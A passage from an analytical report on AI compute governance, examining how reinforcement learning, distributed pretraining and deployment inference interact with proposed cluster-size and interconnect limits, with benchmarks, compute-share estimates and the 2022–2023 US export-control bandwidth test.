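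Pipeline parallelism divides the model by layers instead. One group of chips holds the first half of the layers and sends about 14 kilobytes per token to another group, which holds the second half. The next token can start when the result returns. With the same 10-millisecond delay each way, the link would add less than 11 minutes to the rollout. SYNTHETIC-2's contributors split DeepSeek-R1 across servers this way.

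Pipeline parallelism makes scheduling awkward and, for now, has weaker software support. When Kimi K3 came out, vLLM, a popular program for running models, could not combine pipeline parallelism with speculative decoding, a technique that speeds up generation by guessing several tokens ahead. Quilici and colleagues describe the resulting performance on B200 servers as "horrible", though vLLM's developers have since added the combination. A cap on link speed therefore rules out one efficient way of running a very large model, but the model can still be run in other ways.

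### What small groups of chips do to the price of rollouts

A tight cap on scale-up domains would often reduce efficiency even where a copy of the model fits. When the experts are spread over more chips, each chip stores fewer of them and can serve more tokens each time it reads their weights.

The best-matched public test, SemiAnalysis' *GB200 NVL72 vs B200 on DeepSeek R1 670B* (May 2026), compares a 72-chip rack with eight-chip servers running the same model on the same inference software. Each chip in the rack can send 900 gigabytes a second to the others. Each B200 can send data at the same rate within its server, but at only 50 gigabytes a second between servers. The table compares the two systems at equal generation speeds, and throughput includes both tokens read and tokens written.

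| Speed of each rollout | Time to write 32,000 tokens | Rack's throughput per chip, relative to servers | Servers' cost per token, relative to the rack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 tokens/s | 21 minutes | 1.15 times | 1.01 times |
| 75 tokens/s | 7 minutes | 1.35 times | 1.19 times |
| 100 tokens/s | 5.3 minutes | 2.23 times | 1.96 times |
| 125 tokens/s | 4.3 minutes | 4.39 times | 3.87 times |
| 150 tokens/s | 3.6 minutes | 3.30 times | 2.91 times |
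| 200 tokens/s | 2.7 minutes | 1.30 times | 1.15 times |
| 250 tokens/s | 2.1 minutes | 0.97 times | 0.85 times |

The rack's advantage is largest at the middle speed settings because the best setup there spreads the experts over as many as 32 chips. NVLink is fast enough for the chips to exchange tokens while they calculate. On the slower network between servers, the exchanges take longer than the calculations, so the chips have to wait. At the slowest and fastest settings, the best rack configurations used groups of only four or eight chips, which a single server can match.

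A chatbot company has to answer at a speed its customers will accept, but a developer generating rollouts has no customers waiting and can use the slower speeds in the table. On the servers, a million tokens cost 4.4 cents at 25 tokens a second and 58 cents at 125. Slow rollouts on the servers also cost less than fast ones on the rack, which cost 15 cents per million tokens.

Staleness limits how slowly rollouts can be generated. If the trainer updates the policy every five minutes, a rollout of 32,000 tokens at 25 tokens a second is about four updates old when it finishes, which good methods can tolerate. At the same speed, an agent that writes 200,000 tokens would take more than two hours and fall 27 updates behind. It would still be nine updates behind at 75 tokens a second and about five behind at 125. Long agent tasks therefore push developers towards the speeds at which small domains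 are at the greatest disadvantage.

Newer measurements of agent work support the same conclusion, though less clearly. In SemiAnalysis's results for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion weights, the rack has 4.1 times the throughput per chip at 90 tokens a second, 2.9 times at 155 and 1.5 times at 220. SemiAnalysis warns that the figures for some setups include only the chips that read prompts or only those that write answers, so the comparison may overstate the rack's advantage. A second benchmark, reported in Artificial Analysis's *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026), also found clear gains for racks in the number of coding agents each chip could serve.

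Other results depend heavily on software. Kimi K2.5 reached 3.1 times the peak throughput per chip on a rack, but the two systems divided the work differently, and the rack's best result used a group of eight chips to write the answers, so spreading experts beyond eight chips cannot by itself explain the gap. For MiniMax M3, with 428 billion weights, eight-chip servers beat racks on cost. SemiAnalysis' *MiniMax M3 on AgentX* attributes this to a bottleneck in the program that assigns requests to chips and a lack of code tuned for wide groups, so better software could restore the rack's lead.

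A cap of eight chips per domain would probably raise the price of moderate-length rollouts by no more than about 20%, but it could double or even quadruple the price of long agent tasks with the largest models. If rollouts account for 80% of a run's cost, those increases would make the whole run 16%, 80% or 240% more expensive. The extra cost could stop a small company, but a government or a large company might simply pay it.

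These estimates assume a looser rule than MIRI's. An eight-chip B200 server equals about 18 H100-equivalents, slightly above the limit of sixteen. The servers in the DeepSeek-R1 test also passed processed prompts to one another over a 400 Gbit/s network. A rule that removed that network would raise the estimates further, but the benchmark does not measure by how much.

### What the trainer's chips exchange

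Training takes much more memory than generating rollouts. Besides the weights, the trainer holds their gradients, a 32-bit master copy and Adam's two running averages for each weight. *ZeRO* gives the usual total as sixteen bytes per weight, excluding the intermediate results needed for the backward pass. For a trillion weights that is 16,000 GB, enough to fill 200 H100s, whereas thirteen can hold an 8-bit copy for generation.

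By the same count, sixteen H100s can hold the training state of a model with at most 80 billion weights. Developers can reduce the memory needed on the chips by storing the averages in fewer bits or by moving data to ordinary computer memory when the chips aren't using it. Training only a LoRA adapter saves far more memory, but an adapter isn't enough for every task. When it isn't, the trainer for a trillion-weight model is difficult to fit under MIRI's limit, which is the strongest evidence against the claim that RL escapes such limits.

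Composer 2's trainer updated all the weights. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* gives an expert parallelism of eight for the RL stage, so each group of eight chips divided the experts among themselves and had to exchange data during the forward pass. The backward pass repeats those exchanges, which brings the total to about 12 to 20 MB per token, depending on how many of a token's experts are on the same chip.

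An H100 running at 30% of its peak speed needs about 0.65 milliseconds to do the training arithmetic for one of these tokens. Moving the data takes 4 to 7 milliseconds at 25 Gbit/s, so the chip would spend most of its time waiting. At 400 Gbit/s, a common speed inside data centres, moving the data takes 0.2 to 0.4 milliseconds and can overlap with the arithmetic. Cursor overlapped the two by splitting the tokens into small batches and computing on one while another was in transit. Its B300s calculate faster than H100s, so they need faster links.

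The trainer also used a context parallelism of eight, which divides a long rollout among eight chips. Later tokens depend on earlier ones, so each chip needs information about the parts that the others hold. Later tokens take more work because the model compares each with everything before it, so Cursor cut each rollout into sixteen chunks and gave every chip one early chunk and one late one. During continued pretraining, when typical texts were shorter, Cursor had used a context parallelism of only two.

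This exchange moves much less data than the one between experts. The chips send a compressed record of each token, about 1.2 kilobytes per layer, and each chip reconstructs the rest. For a rollout of 256,000 tokens, a chip receives about 16 GB in the forward pass, which would take five seconds at 25 Gbit/s. The expert traffic for that chip's share of the rollout would take two to four minutes at the same speed. Long contexts require more chips in the trainer, but fast links are essential because of the expert traffic.

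Both groups have eight members, the number of accelerators in a standard server, so a cap of eight chips per scale-up domain would not by itself have prevented Cursor's arrangement. The trainer would have been more vulnerable to a limit on total linked computing power or on the links between servers, because it also spread the weights across groups, which had to exchange weights and gradients at every step.

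### When the trainer sets the pace

Composer 2's trainer had some spare capacity. Cursor writes that the backward pass was not a bottleneck, so the company could run that pass in a slower, more precise number format. A legal limit could force a developer to use a much smaller trainer, and then extra rollout workers would stop speeding up the run.

Even if the memory problem did not exist, sixteen H100s running at 30% of their peak speed could train a model that uses 32 billion weights per token on only about 64 billion tokens a month. Reflection's Beam run generated more than 100 million rollouts in four weeks. If such a run averaged 10,000 tokens per rollout and used a model of this kind, the sixteen H100s would need about 16 months to train on them all.

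The developer could respond by generating many more rollouts than the trainer can use and keeping only the most informative ones, as INTELLECT-2 already did to some extent. This makes better use of a trainer of fixed size and shifts still more of the computing to remote sites, but the returns diminish once all the rollouts it keeps are informative. Several small trainers could also share the updates through a method such as PULSELoCo, which its developers have tested only on models small enough for each trainer to hold.

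### Pretraining over slow links

Pretraining spends all its compute on forward and backward passes over existing text. It has no separate generation stage to send elsewhere, so spreading it across sites means spreading the trainer itself. DiLoCo is the best-known method for this, and PULSELoCo builds on it.

Suppose two sites start with the same model, in which one particular weight is 1.00. Each site trains alone for 30 steps on its own share of the text. The weight ends at 0.90 at one site and 0.94 at the other, so it has fallen by 0.10 and 0.06. The sites exchange these movements and average them:

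(0.10 + 0.06) / 2 = 0.08

Applying the average directly would give 0.92. DiLoCo instead treats 0.08 as a gradient and passes it to a second optimiser, which adds momentum from earlier rounds. If the weight was already falling, it might end at 0.90. Both sites then start the next round from that value. They have exchanged data once in 30 steps, which reduces total traffic thirtyfold.

The whole model still has to cross the link at the end of each round, so a later version sends it in pieces while training continues. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) used 24 pieces and exchanged one at every step. In their system, a failed or slow site does not stop the others, because a central program merges updates from whichever sites are ready and gives more weight to those that have processed more text.

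The method needed about a hundredth of the bandwidth of ordinary training. A model with 5 billion weights, trained across eight sites on a trillion tokens, averaged 69.8% on text tests, compared with 70.1% for conventional training. Results were also close for models with up to 9 billion weights and for small mixture-of-experts models. After the same short post-training, the model scored lower than the conventional one on a knowledge test but higher on mathematics, so pretraining across sites did not clearly make it a worse starting point for post-training.

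Most of these experiments simulated failures and distance, but Google DeepMind (2026) also trained a model with 12 billion weights across four regions of the United States, using links of 2 to 5 Gbit/s, well below MIRI's threshold of 25 Gbit/s.

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger test under harder conditions, in which unvetted contributors pretrained a 72-billion-weight model on 1.1 trillion tokens. Each contributor supplied at least eight B200s. Up to 20 contributors took part in each round, and at least 70 took part over the whole run.

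In every round, the contributors trained alone for 20 minutes and then exchanged updates for about 70 seconds, so their chips computed for 94.5% of the time. The method sent only the largest 64 of every 4,096 changes, in 2-bit form, and saved the rest for later rounds, which made each message more than 146 times smaller. The paper gives download speeds of up to 500 Mbit/s per node, but at that rate, collecting 2 GB from each of 19 others would take ten minutes. The 70 seconds would make sense if the limit applied to each chip, giving each contributor about 4 Gbit/s.

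Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad knowledge test. LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta trained conventionally on almost twice as many tokens, scored 65.6%, and K2, a conventionally trained model with 65 billion weights, scored 65.5%. Covenant-72B scored lower than both on two tests of common-sense reasoning. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the models used different data and training methods. LLaMA-2 dates from 2023, so a model that matches it is far behind the current frontier.

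For a cluster-size limit, the amount of computing matters more than the scores. Training 72 billion weights on 1.1 trillion tokens takes about 4.8 × 10²³ operations, nearly half of the ceiling in MIRI's draft and 48 times the level at which monitoring would begin. Each contributor had at least about 18 H100-equivalents, so the size test would have applied to all of them, though the smallest was only just above the threshold.

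Memory may limit this approach before bandwidth does. Every contributor had to hold and train a complete copy of the model. At sixteen bytes per weight, Covenant-72B needs about 1,150 GB, which is most of the memory in an eight-B200 server. A trillion-weight model would need more than 80 B200s at each site, unless the sites also split the model between them.

Bandwidth is a less certain barrier. In Epoch AI's hypothetical run with 72 trillion weights, exchanging updates over 25 Gbit/s links would take nearly 13 hours. Compressing the updates by a factor of 146 would cut that to just over five minutes. With five seconds of computing per step, the sites would then spend about 11% of their time on exchanges if they made one every 500 steps, but two-thirds if they made one every 30. Less frequent exchanges tend to make the model worse, and the hypothetical model is a thousand times larger than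 Covenant-72B. Frontier pretraining over such links may be possible on these figures, but nobody has shown that it works.

### Starting from a downloaded model

A developer can avoid most of this difficulty by starting from a model that someone else pretrained, as Cursor and Prime Intellect did. A trillion-weight model stored at 8 bits per weight takes about five minutes to download at 25 Gbit/s, or 22 hours over a 100 Mbit/s household connection, and the developer has to download it only once.

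Quilici and colleagues class two models with openly available weights, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K3, as frontier models. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* gives developer-reported scores on SWE-bench Multilingual of 73.0% for Kimi K2.5 and 77.8% for the closed model Claude Opus 4.6, though the gap was wider in Cursor's tests. A limit on pretraining introduced today would therefore leave every developer with a good starting point for RL, since nobody can recall weights that people have already copied.

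Such a limit would have more effect over time. If it stopped new large pretraining runs, the downloadable models would stop improving, and progress would depend on how much RL can improve an ageing base model. The evidence on that is mixed. INTELLECT-2 improved little on its starting model, which had already had extensive RL. Composer 2 gained a great deal, but only after Cursor had continued pretraining on a large cluster.

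Starting from a downloaded model also doesn't reduce the size of the trainer. The strongest open models are getting bigger. At sixteen bytes per weight, updating all of Kimi K3 would take 44,800 GB of memory, the capacity of 560 H100s, not counting the memory needed to process rollouts.

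## What compute records say about the shift towards inference-like work

The trainer and pretraining still need fast links, so how far RL weakens cluster-size limits depends on how much of a developer's compute goes to other work. Developers rarely publish that share. Most available numbers are outsiders' estimates, and the rest come from a few company disclosures and some measurements in small experiments.

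### Final runs and the rest of research

A final training run produces the model that a company releases. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, Epoch AI, 2026) compares the cost of these runs with three companies' total spending on R&D compute.

| Company | Period of spending | Spending on R&D compute | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
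| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their total spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. OpenAI's total is Epoch AI's own estimate. The cost of the final runs is an estimate for all three companies, from the formula

cost = operations / (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

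where peak speed is in operations per second and utilisation is the fraction of it that a job achieves. At 25% utilisation and $2 an hour, 10²⁴ operations on H100-class chips take 1.1 million chip-hours and cost about $2.2 million.

RL takes more chip time than pretraining for the same number of operations because generating text leaves much of each chip's arithmetic capacity unused. Denain and Wu assume a utilisation of 15% to 35% for pretraining. For RL, they assume 5% to 20% in their main text but 1% to 10% in their appendix, and they do not explain the discrepancy. At the geometric midpoints of these ranges, an RL operation takes 2.3 times as much chip time as a pretraining operation using the main text's figures, and 7.2 times as much using the appendix's.

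The shares in the table are uncertain. About 40% of MiniMax's final-run spending is a guess at the cost of one video model, Hailuo 02, which could have cost from $5 million to $51 million. Without the company's video models, final runs fall to 12.2% of its spending, but that figure is too low because the total still includes the research behind those models. Even so, final runs would make up most of a company's spending only if they cost more than twice the estimate for MiniMax, more than four times for Z.ai and more than five times for OpenAI.

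The remaining money pays for experiments, synthetic data and models that the companies never release. Denain and Wu do not divide it further, but not all of it is inference-like, because many experiments are training runs that need fast links. Separate experiments do not need links to one another, so a limit as high as the one in the Biden order would not affect most of this work, whereas MIRI's limit of sixteen H100-equivalents would apply to many of the experiments.

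These shares may also be a poor guide to how a developer trying to evade a limit would divide its compute. A company that copies methods others have tested can skip much of the experimentation, as Denain and Wu point out, so its final run would take a larger share of its compute. MiniMax's figure fits that explanation, but Z.ai's does not.

### RL compared with pretraining

When the EU drafted its AI Act, pretraining took 90% to 99% of the compute used to train a model, according to Epoch AI. That share began to change rapidly with OpenAI's release of o1 in September 2024. The table gives the public figures for several models.

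| Model | RL or post-training compute as a share of pretraining compute | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | About 100% | Chart shown by its developer, xAI |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 20% | Estimate by Epoch AI |
| o1 | Probably under 10% | Estimate by Epoch AI |
| Qwen models | About 5% | Estimate by Kourabi and Patel |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Probably under 5% | Estimate by Kourabi and Patel |

The last two estimates come from *RL Environments and RL for Science* by the SemiAnalysis analysts Kourabi and Patel (2026), who do not explain how they derived them. They believe Google used more post-training for Gemini 3, but still little compared with other leading developers.

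The closest thing to a disclosure of RL's share of training compute is a chart in xAI's Grok 4 launch video from July 2025. It has bars for pretraining and RL, which Ord reads as roughly equal in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* If the bars count operations, RL took about 70% of the chip time under Denain and Wu's main assumption and 88% under the one in their appendix. This is the largest RL share on public record, and xAI trained the model on one of the largest clusters, with 200,000 accelerators in its Colossus data centre.

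A small share of the compute can still change a model greatly. R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024 rose from 10% to 71% during RL that used a fifth as much compute as pretraining. Kourabi and Patel also report that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same pretrained model, GPT-4o, and made its progress through post-training for 18 months. A freeze on new pretraining would not have stopped that progress, although other developers gained much from larger pretraining runs over the same period.

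No public estimate appears to exist of how training compute is split between pretraining and RL for the leading models of late 2026, such as GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.1. Projecting the older figures forward would be risky. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that compute for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months, compared with four- to fivefold a year for pretraining. But it expected this pace to last little more than a year, because once RL takes up most of the training compute, tripling RL means nearly tripling the total.

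The most recent evidence is qualitative. In a November 2026 talk, *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, Lambert (2026) said that the resources needed for complete, frontier-level post-training were rapidly putting it out of reach for many researchers, much as had happened with pretraining by early 2023. This suggests that post-training has become expensive in absolute terms, though it could still be a modest share of a leading company's budget.

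### How much of the compute could be loosely coupled

An invented budget shows how these shares combine. Suppose a developer spends 40% of a model's compute on pretraining, 40% on RL and 20% on generating synthetic data, and that rollouts account for four-fifths of the RL. The loosely coupled share is

0.40 × 0.80 + 0.20 = 0.52

or 52%. The other 48% consists of pretraining and the trainer's part of RL.

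None of the companies above has disclosed such a budget, and each assumption could be far off. The four-fifths share for generation matches INTELLECT-2, but *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) counts generation as only a quarter of RL operations, because the trainer uses every token once. The table shows the loosely coupled share for different values of generation's share of RL and of RL's size relative to pretraining, with synthetic data fixed at 20% of the total.

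| RL relative to pretraining | Rollouts are a quarter of RL | Rollouts are half of RL | Rollouts are four-fifths of RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5%, as estimated for Qwen | 21% | 22% | 23% |
| 20%, as estimated for R1-Zero | 23% | 27% | 31% |
| Equal, as for Grok 4 | 30% | 40% | 52% |
| Ten times as large | 38% | 56% | 78% |

Across the range of public figures, the size of RL relative to pretraining has the largest effect on how much of its work a developer can disperse. If rollouts are four-fifths of RL, moving from Qwen's ratio to Grok 4's adds 29 percentage points to the share that can be dispersed. Varying the rollouts' share of RL changes that figure by only two points at Qwen's ratio, but by 22 at Grok 4's and by 40 if RL is ten times as large as pretraining. A developer that does a lot of RL can therefore disperse much more of its work if it also discards many rollouts.

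Twenty per cent is a generous allowance for synthetic data, since it equals half the pretraining compute. For Microsoft's phi-4, which Epoch AI calls a relatively extreme case, generating the data took about a quarter as much compute as pretraining. Applying phi-4's ratio to the example lowers the loosely coupled share from 52% to 47%, and removing synthetic data lowers it to 40%. If the example instead uses Qwen's small amount of RL, removing synthetic data lowers the share from 23% to 4%.

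Scoring can add to the loosely coupled work. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) includes the compute used by a reward model, a second model that grades rollouts when a simple program cannot. If the reward model is as large as the policy and the trainer uses every token, generation and grading together make up 40% of RL operations, compared with 25% for generation when there is no reward model.

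All these percentages are shares of operations. If RL and synthetic data generation both run at the midpoint of Denain and Wu's utilization estimates for RL, the 52% becomes about 67% of chip-hours using the figures in their main text, or 79% using those in their appendix.

Neither percentage directly gives the cluster size a developer needs, because pretraining and RL happen at different times. Suppose the shares in the original example are chip time, and the whole project would take 10,000 chips 100 days. A cluster of 4,800 chips could do all the tightly coupled work in the same 100 days, with 83 days for pretraining and 17 for the trainer's part of RL. The remote sites would then need about 19,000 chips to generate all the rollouts in those 17 days. With a smaller cluster, the project would take longer.

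A developer that starts from a downloaded model can leave pretraining out of its own budget. *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) describes how Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, built SWE-2 from the open model Kimi K3, which had already been through extensive RL for coding. Further RL added five or six points on many tests. This brought SWE-2 near the frontier on some tests, such as FrontierCode, where the score rose from 44.2% to 50.0%, compared with 53.3% for GPT-6 Astra. SWE-2 remained far behind on others, such as Terminal-Bench 4, where the score rose from 21.5% to 27.3%, less than half of GPT-6 Astra's 57.9%.

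### How little each rollout teaches

Toby Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, has made two arguments that RL will become too expensive to keep scaling up. One is about how much a model can learn from a rollout, which he measures in bits in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

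In pretraining, every token of text tells the model something. Ord estimates that a token carries at most 16 bits, and about 3 for most of pretraining, when the model can already guess much of what comes next. In RL, a task with a pass-or-fail result tells the model at most one bit, however long the rollout is. If p is the chance of success, the result is worth

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

bits. That is 1 bit when the model succeeds half the time, 0.81 when it succeeds a quarter of the time and 0.08 when it succeeds once in a hundred attempts. A rollout of 10,000 tokens therefore yields less than 0.0001 bits per token, and an agent task of a million tokens less than a millionth of a bit per token.

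Ord notes that the figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, and that a bit of information about whether a method works may be worth far more than a bit about the wording of an internet comment. Developers can also give credit for partial success. He suspects that RL will keep producing deep improvements in the skills developers train, but that these will be narrower than the improvements from pretraining.

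Some developers already extract more information from each rollout. *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes how Cursor looked for specific mistakes, such as a call to a nonexistent tool, and inserted a hint at that point. Cursor then trained the model to behave without the hint as it did with the hint. This gives the model feedback on many individual tokens instead of a single score for a rollout that may be hundreds of thousands of tokens long.

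The information argument does not by itself mean that rollouts will take a larger share of RL operations. Longer rollouts take more compute both to generate and to train on, so the split stays roughly the same. Harder tasks do raise the share spent on generation, because more rollouts go to waste. Cursor made its tasks harder as Composer 2.5 began to solve most of them, and it used 25 times as many synthetic tasks as for Composer 2.

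### Whether RL will keep growing

Ord's other argument uses the charts that OpenAI published with o1, which plot the model's AIME score against RL compute and against inference compute. The score rose from about 33% to 66% with a hundredfold increase in RL compute, and from about 20% to 80% with a hundredfold increase in inference compute, so the RL line is about half as steep. Ord estimates that going from 20% to 80% takes 100 times as much inference compute but 10,000 times as much RL compute. The training curve for o3 and comparisons between o1, o3 and GPT-5 roughly fit this pattern.

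Such poor returns did not matter while RL used only a small share of training compute. If RL uses 1% as much compute as pretraining, making it ten times larger raises the total by only about 9%. Once RL and pretraining use equal compute, the same increase multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord thought in November 2025 that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were probably close to that point, with room for one or two more tenfold or hundredfold increases.

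Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) disputes how much the charts can show, because OpenAI removed the compute numbers from the original axes and Ord read the slopes from a handful of points. Better methods can also change the slope. Khatri and colleagues' improved recipe gained more than twice as much as GRPO from each increase in compute, though at much smaller scales than o1. OpenAI also had little reason to make RL efficient while it was a small part of the cost. Epoch AI accepts that on tasks a model can already solve with enough thinking, more inference is often a cheaper way to improve results than more RL. But RL can also let a model solve tasks that no amount of inference would have solved before.

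The objection to the 10,000-fold figure is persuasive, since a rule based on one company's early models cannot establish the returns of later methods. Whether or not the figure is right, once RL takes up most of the budget, spending on it can grow only as fast as the budget.

Ord's and Epoch AI's views differ less in their implications for cluster limits than they seem to. If RL starts level with pretraining and grows tenfold, as Ord thinks possible, it becomes 91% of the combined compute of the two. If rollouts use four-fifths of RL compute and developers generate no synthetic data, 73% of training compute would be loosely coupled. On Ord's view, the shift could therefore go a long way before it stalled, and developers would then put additional compute into running models. If Epoch AI is right that returns to RL are better than Ord thinks, developers have more reason to expand it, though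 methods that waste fewer rollouts would limit the share of compute used for generation.

In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (2026), Ord describes all forms of compute scaling as inefficient, with steady gains requiring exponentially growing inputs. His case therefore does not imply a return to pretraining.

*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* directly measures the best split of compute between pretraining and RL, though on a very small scale. In its experiments, chess models trained on human games and then on chess puzzles, with RL starting at different points in pretraining. The best RL share was 5% for a model with 20 million weights and a small total budget, and 32% with the largest budgets. Extra compute helped more in pretraining until the model was reasonably good, and more in RL after that. If language models behave similarly, the RL share should grow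 with budgets, but chess puzzles have clear answers and a tiny vocabulary, so the percentages may not carry over.

### Inference during training and at deployment

Developers use inference to build a model when they generate rollouts and synthetic data, and a finished model uses inference whenever someone gives it a task. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, calls these inference-during-training and inference-at-deployment. The distinction matters because limits on building models can apply to inference-during-training, while inference-at-deployment increases what existing models can do.

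DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero used search both in training and in games after training. During training, a model played batches of 25,000 games against itself, searching through possible moves before each turn. DeepMind then trained the model to predict the moves the search had found, and repeated the process. The final model reached a rating of 3,055 without search, comparable to a professional player, and 5,185 with it. Training had put part of the benefit of search into the weights, but the extra inference used for search in each game still added more than 2,000 points.

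Ord considers whether language models could improve through the same cycle of searching and learning from the results. When he wrote, he had seen no example of this working, and he thought the gains might soon stop. If it did work, most of the extra compute would go into generating outputs, which developers could do on separate clusters.

A rule on training can cover the inference done during training if it is written to count it, as MIRI's draft does with reinforcement learning. The EU AI Act counts synthetic data generation towards a model's training compute, according to Epoch AI, whereas the Biden order did not.

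A ceiling on training compute does not limit the compute used for inference at deployment. Ord gives the example of a model trained with 10²⁴ operations, which is also MIRI's upper ceiling. With 10,000 times as much inference, it might perform like a model trained with 10²⁷ operations on particular tasks. He cautions that current methods often stop improving after a few tenfold increases in inference.

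The extra inference also uses up capacity. A site with sixteen H100s running the 32-billion-parameter model at Hugging Face's estimated speed can write about 166,000 answers a day, each 10,000 tokens long. That is enough for 10,000 attempts at each of about 17 problems. A hundred such sites could handle about 1,700 problems a day with almost no traffic between them. One site might be enough for someone who needs answers to a few hard questions, but replacing a large workforce would take far more chips, whether or not they were linked.

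A fixed number of chips also becomes more useful over time. Epoch AI estimates, very roughly, that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls five- to tenfold a year. On the mathematics test FrontierMath, o4-mini used 43 million tokens to reach about 27% accuracy in April 2025, and GPT-5.2 used only 5 million that December. Because GPT-5.2 has a higher price per token, the cost fell about threefold over those eight months. Part of the long-term trend comes from better chips, which a limit in H100-equivalents already takes into account, but better models and software let the same permitted hardware do more.

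Testing a model when its training ends may not reveal what it can do with much more inference compute. Tillman (2026) argues in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* that some recent models keep improving when given far more compute per task than they ever used in training. He calls this compute extrapolation and expects it to improve as developers get better at managing long contexts and groups of agents.

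### Repeated attempts and teams of agents

Repeated attempts are the easiest kind of extra inference to spread out. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, fifty independent attempts give a 92% chance of at least one success. The user still needs a way to recognise the right answer, such as running a program's tests. In practice, attempts by the same model tend to fail for the same reasons, so more attempts don't help with problems the model can't solve.

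Repeated attempts can partly substitute for RL. In the chess experiments, RL clearly raised the chance that a single attempt would succeed, but for the larger models it barely raised, and sometimes slightly lowered, the chance that at least one of sixteen attempts would. A developer with a reliable checker and spare chips could therefore recover some of the performance lost to a limit on RL, but would gain more from a better pretrained model.

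Teams of agents can also divide a task that is too long for one agent. A coordinating model splits up the work, other copies do the parts in parallel, and the coordinator combines the results. Doubleword, a company that sells access to models, cites Moonshot's report that a trained coordinator raised Kimi K2.5's score on BrowseComp, a web research test, by 17.8 points and cut the waiting time by a factor of 4.5. In Doubleword's own test on a large collection of files, a team processed all of it with 5.6 million tokens. A single agent used 27.7 million tokens on the first 7%, mostly because it kept rereading its own history. A better-designed single agent would have wasted fewer tokens, so the comparison exaggerates the advantage of a team.

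Large teams of agents have had mixed results on harder projects. Cursor assigned one to build a web browser from scratch, and Lin describes the result in *Agent swarms and the new model economics* as a successful proof of concept that fell far short of polished software. Writing code in parallel is harder than reading files in parallel because the parts have to fit together.

Ord suggests that teams of agents may become competitive with one agent reasoning for longer once a task exceeds what a model can read at once, about a million tokens for GPT-5.6 Sol. A single agent must then work from a summary of its earlier thinking, which removes some of its advantage over a team whose members read one another's summaries. He calls the comparison tricky to settle. Sharing summaries takes almost no bandwidth. If ten agents each share a 10,000-token summary, each receives about 360 kilobytes from the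 other nine, which a household connection can deliver in well under a second.

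## What happened when export controls limited link speed

Between October 2022 and November 2023, the United States allowed Nvidia to sell powerful accelerators to China as long as their links were slow. This rule is the closest any government has come to an interconnect cap. It applied to individual chips, and its best-documented result is a pretraining run, so it is better evidence about how developers adapt to slow links than about RL.

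### A speed limit for exported chips

The limit appeared in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). A chip that met two tests needed a licence for China, which the government would normally refuse. The first test was a total transfer rate of at least 600 gigabytes a second, counting both directions and every connection except those to working memory. The second was a processing score of at least 4,800, calculated as

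bits per operation × trillions of operations per second

A chip that performs 300 trillion 16-bit operations a second therefore scores exactly 4,800.

A chip needed a licence only if it met both tests, so Nvidia could keep selling in China by slowing the links without reducing computing power. It modified the A100 this way to make the A800, and the H100 to make the H800.

| Chip | Processing score | NVLink speed, both directions | Licence needed under the 2022 tests | Licence needed under the 2023 tests |
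|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 GB/s | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 GB/s | No | Yes |
| H100 | About 15,800 | 900 GB/s | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | About 15,800 | 400 GB/s | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 GB/s | No | No |

### Why the government dropped the test

A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security removed "interconnect bandwidth" from the tests, citing public comments, recent technology and its own analysis of the first rule's effect on national security. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) explains more specifically that the government had learned that some chips outside the 2022 tests offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability" to those it had restricted. The government had thus judged that slower links did not limit training capability enough, though the phrase gives no measure of how much they had limited it.

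From November 2023, any chip with a score of 4,800 or more needed a licence, whatever the speed of its links, so the A800 and H800 lost their exemption. The Bureau wrote in one reply to a comment that it was keeping the transfer-rate test, but the revised entry has no such test.

The Bureau also added a test of performance density, which is the processing score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. A chip scoring only 1,600 now needed a licence if its density was 5.92 or more. Without this test, a buyer could have combined many small chips to match a few restricted ones. An official quoted by Export Compliance Daily was concerned about workarounds that "string them together". The government had stopped relying on slow links to prevent buyers from combining chips, and restricted the chips' computing power instead.

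### How DeepSeek trained V3

DeepSeek trained V3, the model it built R1 on, with 2,048 H800 chips, eight per server. According to *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025), the training covered 14.8 trillion tokens and took 2.788 million chip-hours, or about 57 days on that cluster.

In *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, the company's engineers later described several ways they had adapted the model to the hardware (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025). They report that the H800's links within a server carry 200 gigabytes a second in each direction, of which about 160 are usable. Each chip also has a connection to other servers that carries 50 gigabytes a second, of which about 40 are usable.

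- DeepSeek avoided tensor parallelism during training. This technique splits the calculations within each layer across several chips, which then have to combine their partial results. It was inefficient on the slower NVLink.
- It limited each token to experts in at most four servers. A token uses eight of V3's 256 routed experts, which could otherwise be in eight different servers. DeepSeek sent the token once to each server it needed and used NVLink to pass it to the right chips there. This at least halved the worst-case traffic between servers, but it also restricted which experts the model could combine.
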